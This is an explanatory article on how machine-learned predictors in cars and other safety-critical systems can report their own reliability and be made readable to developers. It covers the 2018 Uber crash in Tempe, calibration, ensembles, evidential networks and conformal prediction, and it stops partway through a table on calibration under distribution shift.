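# Self-reported reliability and interpretability of predictors in safety-critical machine learning

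## Why ask a model to report its own reliability and to be readable?

Many products whose failure can injure or kill people, including cars, aircraft and medical devices, now contain machine-learned predictors. A predictor is a model that engineers fit to example data so that it turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "pedestrian ahead" or a planned path. Every predictor makes mistakes, and engineers have two broad ways to cope with them. They can build the predictor to indicate how far to trust each output, or build it so that its developers can read and check its logic as they would ordinary code. These properties are independent. For example, a large neural network may give excellent confidence scores even though its developers can't follow its logic, and a short list of if-then rules may be easy to read but give no hint of when it is likely to be wrong.

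Engineers have argued about both properties most concretely in the case of road vehicles, where one fatal crash involved the two together.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo driven by experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the independent US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

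The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and used the label to assign a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along it. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its previously recorded positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

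The software kept changing her label. It labelled her "vehicle" from radar data 5.6 seconds before impact, then used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to label her "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" at 4.2. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the label switched several times between those two, and after that it changed to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she was either stationary or traffic moving along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

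By then only hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber's engineers had set the software to delay hard braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. By the end of that second, the braking that the software permitted could no longer prevent a collision, and the software was not designed to brake just to make one less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

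The NTSB named the operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

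Still, the software's label for the woman changed several times in about a second, which was evidence against all of the labels. The software was designed to sound an alert and hand back control after a sensor error or a system fault, but it reported no fault on that trip, so unstable labels evidently did not count as one. The NTSB's figures suggest that braking 2.7 seconds before impact, when the label stopped flipping between "vehicle" and "other", might have stopped the car before it reached her. The car was then roughly 50 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second, and braking within the software's ordinary limits stops a car from that speed in a little over 40 metres. This estimate leaves out how braking for unstable labels would affect every other trip, and a car that braked each time a label changed might be unusable.

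The crash also left records that people could read. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of what the software had detected, labelled and predicted, and at their request a playback of the sensor data. From these they could trace how a change of label discarded the object's history and led to a wrong predicted path. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and stop delaying the brakes. When Uber re-ran the crash in simulation, a later version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault but weak evidence about others, because the company ran the simulation itself on a case its engineers already knew. The investigators' timeline gives each label and its time, but not which features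 of the lidar data produced "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next.

### A pedestrian detector and a brake

Suppose a car has a simpler system than Uber's, with a camera, a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake that fires when the detector finds a pedestrian close ahead. The detector is the predictor, and it gives a score between 0 and 1 with each answer. If that score carries information about how likely the answer is to be right, it is a reliability estimate.

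A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 images "pedestrian", each with 90% confidence. If about 900 of them contain a pedestrian, the detector is well calibrated at that confidence level. If only 700 do, it is overconfident.

Failure ranking is the ability of the score to put wrong answers below right ones, whatever the numbers are. A score can have this property without being calibrated, or be calibrated without having it. A detector that attaches 90% to every answer and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help find the wrong answers. Another detector might score all its correct answers at 0.99 and all its errors at 0.97. Those numbers are far too high for the errors, but a cut-off at 0.98 would catch every one of them. Which property matters depends on the use. An engineer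 who wants the car to brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 20% needs calibration, because the rule relies on the number itself. An engineer who wants to send the most doubtful one per cent of images to a second sensor needs only failure ranking.

Both properties are measured on a particular set of data, which may not resemble what a car encounters on the road. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Shafaei, Kugele and colleagues (2018) give the example of a driving system that is trained in a country with well-behaved traffic and then used in one where driving is chaotic. Shift can also happen over time. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out that when electric scooters appeared, many training sets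 contained none, and a detector would generally mistake their riders for pedestrians. They add that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution, which is where a car would need it most.

The terms white box and black box describe how much of a model's workings a developer can see. A white-box detector might be a small decision tree with questions such as whether the object is over a metre tall and whether it is moving towards the lane. A developer can follow every branch. With a black-box detector, typically a large neural network, the developer can put in images and observe the answers, but the detector computes them using a vast number of learned weights that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. The difference is one of degree, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is also hard to read.

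### How engineers check ordinary software, and where a learned model breaks the routine

Engineers who write conventional safety-critical software start from a list of hazards. For a programmed emergency brake, the hazard is hitting something ahead. They derive a safety goal from the hazard, then system requirements, then software requirements such as "detect obstacles within 10 metres". Reviewers compare each stage with the one before it. In a walkthrough, the programmer leads colleagues through the code, and in an inspection, reviewers search it for defects. Testers then derive cases from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If the software fails on a known case, someone repairs it. The results go into a safety case, a documented argument that traces each hazard to the code that deals with it. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers work similarly.

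Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked how much of this still applies when the software is learned. They went through each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

Some safety requirements cannot be fully specified. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is precise enough to program, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is not, because nobody can write down a complete set of conditions for being a pedestrian. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description misses a person in a wheelchair. Engineers therefore use machine learning for this task, with training images in place of a specification. The images are a poor substitute because a specification covers every possible input, whereas a training set is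 finite and may leave out the dangerous cases. Training also doesn't verify the model, since it only fits the model to the examples.

Review also fails, at least for a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki argue that walkthrough and inspection are impossible if people can't read the model. An unreadable model also hampers more automatic techniques, such as formal verification and static analysis, because someone has to understand the implementation to interpret their results.

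The pair calculated what share of the standard's checking methods would still apply, giving double weight to the methods that the standard highly recommends. When a specification exists but nobody can read the model, 26% of the verification methods still apply, compared with 97% of the testing methods. When the model is readable but has no specification, about half of each group still applies. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which methods apply, and they don't measure how many accidents the methods prevent. They also treat the two obstacles separately, although a deep pedestrian detector faces both. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), found that about 40% of the techniques for individual software components do not apply to learned ones at all. Some of that loss is harmless because some techniques, such as a rule against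 reusing variable names, have no meaning for a neural network.

The 97% figure gives defenders of black boxes an argument, because a detector can go through nearly all the usual tests whether or not anyone can interpret it. But test results are weaker evidence for a learned model, since its developers accept some error rate and try to keep it low, whereas conventional programmers aim to remove every failure on known inputs. Salay and Czarnecki also point out that a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. They want developers to establish why it passed, which requires some ability to inspect how it works.

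Salay and Czarnecki's most useful observation is that people can find faults in a readable model even without a specification. Everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like, so someone who reads through a pedestrian classifier can spot "bad logic", such as a rule based on the average brightness of the image. Brightness may correlate well with the presence of pedestrians in the training data, but any reader would reject the rule at once. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers choose the most readable type of model that is expressive enough for the job, and justify any less readable choice in the safety case.

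Readable logic lets developers find faults, but only if they look for them, as the Tempe crash shows. The rule that discarded a person's tracking history was a design decision that Uber's own engineers could inspect, and it looks like bad logic to almost anyone who hears it described. It was still in place on the night of the crash, after Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Two entries on one list

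Engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, drew up a list of what can go wrong when a deep neural network does a car's seeing. In it Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, name nine concerns:

- development data that poorly approximate the real world
- a world that changes after training
- incomprehensible behaviour
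- unknown behaviour in rare critical situations
- unreliable confidence information
- brittleness, meaning large errors after small changes to the input
- test data that overlap too much with training data
- dependence on the quality of human labelling
- performance measures that ignore safety, such as counting a missed pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front of the car

Incomprehensible behaviour and unreliable confidence are separate entries because they cause different problems. If developers cannot work out how a detector reaches its answers, they struggle to identify its weaknesses, and standard methods of tracing failures to their causes stop working. If the detector's confidence is unreliable, the car loses the chance to react while driving, for example by relying more on another sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing over to the driver.

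Willers and colleagues match each concern with measures that might reduce it. They list reliable confidence information for five of the nine concerns, including brittleness and change over time. For incomprehensible behaviour they offer only "gray-box" methods, such as highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. They doubt that anyone will turn these networks into white boxes in the foreseeable future, and they warn that the highlighting methods must themselves be shown to be trustworthy. The matching is expert opinion, not an experimental result. It suggests why many engineers put more effort into confidence than into readability, since a good reliability estimate helps with more of the concerns and looks more attainable.

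A network does not report its own reliability by default. Willers and colleagues warn against taking the highest class probability as a measure of trust, because standard networks tend to be overconfident and some can give extremely high scores to inputs unlike anything in training. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), from NVIDIA and Texas A&M University, makes the same point about using such scores to predict failures.

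Abrecht and three other Bosch engineers, one of whom had also worked with her on the original list, later expanded it to fourteen concerns. They kept incomprehensibility and the difficulty of quantifying uncertainty as separate concerns. Because the teams overlap, this is a considered second opinion more than an independent one. Their discussion of brittleness could almost describe what happened in Tempe. In a short video sequence where little changes, a network may detect an object only intermittently, or its confidence may vary widely, and the downstream tracking software has to handle the inconsistency.

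### Readable to whom?

Developers, users and accident investigators all have reasons to want a readable system, but one design may not serve them all. A driver at 45 miles per hour needs a timely warning far more than an explanation of the detector's logic. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. After a crash, investigators need a record of what the system detected and did, which Uber's data largely provided.

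The developer is the main reader here, because only the developer can find and fix bad logic before the car is on the road. Developers therefore need a stricter standard of readability than other users do. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations that describe a model's actual reasoning from justifications, which are learned descriptions of how a human might defend the same answer. Justifications may be easier for a non-technical user to follow, but they are useless to a developer checking safety, since the model may have reached its answer in some other way. According to Mohseni and colleagues, developers already use tools for looking inside networks, though mainly to improve a network's structure and training, and less to support a safety assessment.

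## How can a model estimate its own reliability?

A self-driving car needs a reliability estimate for every camera frame within a fraction of a second, from a computer that also runs the rest of the driving software. Researchers have derived such estimates from the predictor's own output scores, disagreement among several copies of the predictor, the distance between a new image and the training images, or a record of the predictor's past errors.

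### The softmax score and temperature scaling

A neural network that sorts images into classes finishes by computing one number per class, called a logit. Logits can have any size, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, which equals 1 in an ordinary network. The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the softmax score. The score requires no extra computation.

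Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, trace the overconfidence of these scores to the training labels, which assign 100% to one class and 0% to the others and so reward extreme scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident about them. In one of their runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

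To measure the problem, engineers take images left out of training and sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin out of a total of $n$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

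Temperature scaling is the simplest fix. Engineers leave the trained network unchanged and choose the single temperature $T$ that gives the true classes of the held-out images the highest overall probability. A temperature above 1 lowers the top score. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the predictions stay the same.

Suppose the pedestrian detector chooses between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and engineers check it on 1,000 held-out images. The best temperature for the results below is very close to 2. With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1, 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1.

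| Predictions | Correct | Confidence, T = 1 | Gap (points) | Confidence, T = 2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 99% | 9 | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| 300 | 77% | 90% | 13 | 75.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 65% | 80% | 15 | 66.7% | 1.7 |

Scaling reduces the ECE from 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 13 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.8 points to 1.3. Engineers who care about the worst case can use the largest single gap instead, which falls from 15 points to 2. Real networks can improve as much. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the ECE of one image classifier fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

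Temperature scaling has not changed the order of the three groups. With two classes it never changes the order of any scores, so it improves calibration but not failure ranking. With more classes the order can shift a little. Fitting the temperature takes a fraction of a second before deployment, and applying it adds one division per logit at run time. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that newer networks are often better calibrated before scaling than the ones Guo and colleagues studied, and that a temperature fitted on one kind of data can leave the network confidently wrong on another.

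### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A softmax score of 50% can have two different causes. The image may not contain enough information, for example because a parked van hides most of a pedestrian. Or the image may be clear but unlike anything in the training data. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives the example of a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

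A single network's score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but several networks can help to separate them. To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times, usually five, on the same data from different random starting weights. In use, every network receives the image and the car averages their probabilities. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer on familiar images but not on strange ones, so their answers to a strange image often differ.

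Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same input, and the spread of these answers is the uncertainty estimate.

Entropy puts numbers on the split. The entropy of a set of class probabilities, $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equal. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average output $\bar p$:

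$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks. Suppose four networks each give a half-hidden figure a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and each network's entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information, which is the epistemic part, is zero. If instead two networks give the figure in the lion costume a 100% chance and two give it 0%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but each network's entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

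When the output is a position instead of a class, variance can also be used to split the uncertainty into two parts. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between reducible and irreducible doubt as a modelling convention, because the same doubt can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. For example, doubt caused by fog is irreducible for a detector with only a camera, but adding a radar might remove much of it. Mutual information also misses some disagreement between networks. If the networks give spread-out but different answers, their individual entropies are already high, so the mutual information stays small. For such reasons, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026)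 instead measures how much each class's probability varies across models.

The bigger obstacle in a vehicle is computing power. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores only one network but still has to run it many times. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, five in a row take 100, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time instead of 0.4. Running the passes in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware.

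Some versions save computation by repeating only part of it. For example, several sets of final layers can share the same earlier layers. An "epinet" is a small add-on network that adjusts the logits using the main network's late features and random noise. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes sampling it 20 times per image and measuring the disagreement. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that engineers can also treat dropout as measurement noise and calculate its effect through the layers in a single pass, with results comparable to Monte Carlo dropout. However, networks that share most of their weights tend to make the same mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a finding that the members of one popular low-compute ensemble behave almost identically.

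### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance in one pass. Instead of probabilities, it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. In the form given by *probly* (2026):

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

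Vacuity measures lack of evidence. For a clear view of a pedestrian, the two-class detector might output 18 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none against, which gives a probability of 95% and a vacuity of 0.1. For a half-hidden figure, it might output 9 and 9, which gives 50% and the same low vacuity. For something unfamiliar, it ought to output 0 and 0, which also gives 50%, but with the maximum vacuity of 1. The car needs only a single pass through the network to compute this, though engineers have to retrain the network with a special loss.

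The weak point is that loss, which in its standard version adds the squared error of the average prediction to the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. More evidence always narrows the spread, so the network can keep lowering its loss by adding evidence, whether or not it has seen many similar images. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper about clicks on search results, summarises the mathematical result that the distributions that minimise evidential losses put all their probability on a single point. Designers counter this with a penalty that pushes evidence down, and the amount of evidence then depends partly on the penalty's weight. In the settings that *probly* lists, the weight is 1.0 for a collection of small images and 0.01 for a much larger collection. It seems best to treat vacuity as a useful warning signal, not a measurement of what the network doesn't know.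 Gillis and Trappenberg add that the basic design tends to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data, which later versions address by training on unusual examples or by modelling how dense the training data are.

### An output that predicts the errors

Engineers can also train a model to predict its mistakes directly. If the predictor estimates a position, such as the left edge of a pedestrian's box, they add an output for the variance $\sigma^2$ and train both outputs together with the loss

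$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the true position and $\mu$ the predicted one. Suppose the prediction is 10 pixels off. If the network outputs $\sigma = 1$, the loss is 50. If it outputs 10, the loss is about 2.8, and if it outputs 100, the loss is about 4.6. The network does best when $\sigma$ matches the size of its actual error, so it learns to output large values for the kinds of image on which it tends to be far off. Nobody has to label the images by difficulty.

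For a classifier, the extra output can estimate the probability that the main answer is right. Engineers need to train this output on new images, because a large network makes few mistakes on its training images and an error predictor can't learn much from so few.

The extra output adds almost no computation, which makes it attractive for vehicles. It learns from errors on the available data, so it can pick up the effect of blur, distance or a parked van, but nothing in its training covers the lion costume. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) note in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that most direct methods target aleatoric uncertainty, whereas sampling and ensembles usually approximate epistemic uncertainty. The variance loss can also weaken training on the cases the network already fits badly, because a large $\sigma$ shrinks the penalty for being wrong.

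### Distance from the training data

A different approach is to measure how unusual the input is. After training, engineers run the training images through the network and record its features, the list of numbers in its last layer before the logits. For each class $c$ they compute the average $\mu_c$, along with a matrix $\Sigma$ that captures how the features vary together. For a new image with features $f$, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

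$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)}$$

This is roughly the number of standard deviations from the nearest familiar group. Other methods fit a density to the features and treat low density as a warning. Either way, the car needs one pass through the network and a small extra calculation.

The method works only if unusual inputs get unusual features. A network trained only to tell its classes apart may discard whatever makes an input unusual. For example, if it relies only on an upright outline, it could give a tree stump features typical of pedestrians. Several designs therefore limit how much each layer can distort distances, so that inputs far from the training images stay far away in the features.

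Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the prediction is wrong. The detector may correctly label the person in the lion costume despite a large distance, and it may miss a half-hidden pedestrian despite a small one. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty therefore computes two numbers, feature density for unfamiliarity and softmax entropy for ambiguity. A distance such as 14 can be converted to a probability of error only after distances have been compared with actual errors.

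### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee, but conformal prediction can add one to any of them, for any trained model. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability that the engineers choose in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common method.

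Engineers pick an error rate $\alpha$ and collect a calibration set of $n$ labelled images that played no part in training. For each image they compute a score $s_i$ that is high when the network is badly wrong. For a classifier, 1 minus the softmax value of the true class will do. They sort the scores and take as their threshold

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \dots, s_n$$

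where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class whose score is no higher than $\hat q$.

Suppose the detector now distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and other objects. For simplicity, suppose also that there are nine calibration images and the allowed error rate is 20%. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.65 and 0.88. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.65, and the set includes every class with a softmax value of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. A clear image with 0.97 for "pedestrian" gives the set {pedestrian}. An image at dusk with 0.48 for "pedestrian", 0.41 for "cyclist" and little for the rest gives {pedestrian, cyclist}. If no class reaches 0.35, the set is empty. This is valid in theory but impractical in a car, so some variants always include the top class.

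The guarantee, for a new image $X$ with true class $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$, is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

with the upper limit holding when no scores tie. The argument behind it is short. Add the new image's score to the nine old ones. If the ten are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the ranking. The set misses the true class only if the new score comes ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 20%.

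The guarantee holds even if the network's scores are random noise, but the prediction sets then become large and useless. The guarantee does depend on exchangeability, which is hard to satisfy in driving. Frames from one sunny afternoon resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from a snowy night, and 1,000 consecutive frames of the same street amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. Under distribution shift, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

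The guarantee is also an average over all images. If nine objects in ten are vehicles, a method could cover every vehicle, miss every pedestrian and still reach 90%. To fix this, Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each class separately. Engineers compute one threshold from pedestrian images alone and include "pedestrian" in the set whenever its score passes that threshold. For an error rate of 1%, the calibration set needs at least 99 pedestrians, because with fewer the formula points to a score beyond the end of the list. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999.

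The true coverage also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration set. With 1,000 images and a 90% target, it typically falls between 88% and 92%. Running the method in the car takes very little computation, since it only compares scores with a threshold.

### From labels to boxes

An object detector can be wrong in more ways than a classifier because it returns a list of boxes, each with a class and four edges. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) combines predicted variances with conformal prediction on driving images. The detector uses the loss described above to predict a variance for each edge. The conformal step divides each calibration error by the predicted $\sigma$, finds the threshold $\hat q$, and puts a margin of $\hat q \sigma$ on either side of each predicted edge. Blurred, distant pedestrians therefore get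 wider margins than clear, close ones, and the detector needs only a single pass.

Any of the box's four edges can be wrong, so if each edge has error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee for the whole box is only $1-4\alpha$. Most of the experiments used 10% per edge, which guarantees just 60% for the box, though in practice the enlarged boxes fully contained the object in roughly 70% to 75% of cases. A 90% guarantee for the box would require 2.5% per edge and wider margins. To account for uncertainty about the class, the method first builds a prediction set of classes and then uses the widest margin that any class in the set requires. If the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, the box has to be big enough for either.

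These margins protect only the objects that the detector has boxed. A pedestrian with no box gets no margin, which is the worst failure for an automatic braking system. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) treats missing boxes separately, with a guarantee that an image will usually have at least as many predicted boxes as real objects. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't depend on where the boxes are, so two boxes on one car and none on the pedestrian beside it would satisfy it.

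### From boxes to paths

A model that predicts a path needs an uncertainty estimate for each future moment. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) forecasts positions on a highway up to five seconds ahead with either a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. For each moment, it combines noise and disagreement among predictions into an ellipse around the predicted position. A conformal step then rescales the ellipses until they contain the true position about 95% of the time. The ellipses are larger for moments further ahead. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) instead trains a model of people's movements to produce calibrated regions, so that they need no correction afterwards.

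A planner needs the whole path to be safe. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the chance of a violation anywhere along the path by the sum of the error rates at each moment. With 30 moments and 99% coverage at each, the guarantee for the whole path is only 70%. Guaranteeing 99% for the whole path this way would require an error rate of 1 in 3,000 at each moment, and therefore at least about 3,000 calibration examples.

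*JEPA-Shield* (2026) avoids the addition by giving each calibration path a single score, its largest error at any moment and in any coordinate, relative to the error expected there. One threshold on these scores defines a tube that should contain the whole path. The search for a path can still undermine this guarantee. A planner may examine many candidates and choose the one with the best predicted outcome, which favours paths whose predictions happen to be too optimistic, so the chosen path is no longer typical of those the calibration covered. *JEPA-Shield* acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once, and that it applies to the selected path only under an extra assumption.

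*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) directly computes a cautious lower limit on the smallest gap between the car and any other road user along a planned path. It sets the amount of caution from past differences between predicted and actual gaps. Those differences already include the effects of errors in predicting other road users' movements, so these errors don't need a separate guarantee.

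End-to-end systems, which engineers train as a whole from sensor input to driving output, often score a fixed list of candidate paths. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) converts those scores to probabilities with a temperature-scaled softmax, then divides their entropy by the logarithm of the number of candidates. The result is 0 when one path has all the probability and 1 when all paths are equally probable. The system uses it to decide how many paths to carry over from one frame to the next. This measure is limited as a reliability estimate because driving, unlike object classification, may have several correct answers. When a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the entropy is high even though either plan is fine.

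### Self-assessment and a second model

Softmax scores, ensembles, dropout and evidential outputs let a predictor estimate its own reliability. They are convenient because they need no other system, but they share the predictor's weaknesses. If no training image contains an electric scooter, every member of an ensemble may give one the same wrong label.

A distance score or an error predictor attached to the network is partly independent of it. Engineers fit it separately, often on different data, but its input is the network's own features. If the network has already discarded the information that distinguishes a dark coat from a dark road, neither method can recover it.

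A separate model can estimate reliability using its own inputs and rules, but it takes extra computing power and needs testing like any other safety mechanism. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare reliability estimates with diagnostic checks for hardware faults. Before relying on such a check, engineers list the faults that matter, such as "pedestrian missed" or "car mistaken for a pedestrian", and measure what share of each the check catches. *ReflexDiffusion* (2026) has a check of this kind for planned paths. It ignores the planner's confidence and tests whether the sideways acceleration is consistent with the curve and speed, whether it changes too abruptly, and whether the path follows the road. This should catch a physically implausible swerve, but a smooth path through a pedestrian whom the sensors missed would pass all three tests.

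## How far can a reliability estimate be trusted?

Engineers test a reliability estimate by running the predictor on labelled data and comparing the estimate with the actual errors. They can't check a single estimate this way. If a detector gives an image a 70% chance of containing a pedestrian, the image either contains one or doesn't, and neither outcome proves the 70% wrong. Sicking and colleagues note that labels for uncertainty rarely exist, so testers rely on statistics over many predictions.

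The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure of failure ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that a single cut-off separates every error from every correct answer.

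### Calibration on familiar images

In 2005, researchers found that the neural networks of the time usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. By 2017 this was no longer true. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The large network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%. Calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, and when they reduced weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Temperature scaling brought the ECE below 2.5% in every image test, but all the tests used images from the same source as the training images.

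Newer networks are often underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent designs and three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the recent designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a network is overconfident just because networks were in 2017, but temperature scaling still works on data similar to the training data.

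Hekler and colleagues also tested four kinds of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans. Convolutional networks, an older family of designs, were better calibrated than transformers on all four. Medical device makers would therefore have to measure calibration on the kind of image their device uses, since results on web photographs are a poor guide.

### Calibration when conditions change

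Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the best-known test of calibration under distribution shift. They distorted the test images from two collections in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each collection. They measured the ECE of several methods on every version. In the table, "median" is the ECE on the middle version when the versions are ranked by ECE, and a quarter of the versions gave an ECE above the "upper quartile".

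| Method | Small photographs, median | Small photographs, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
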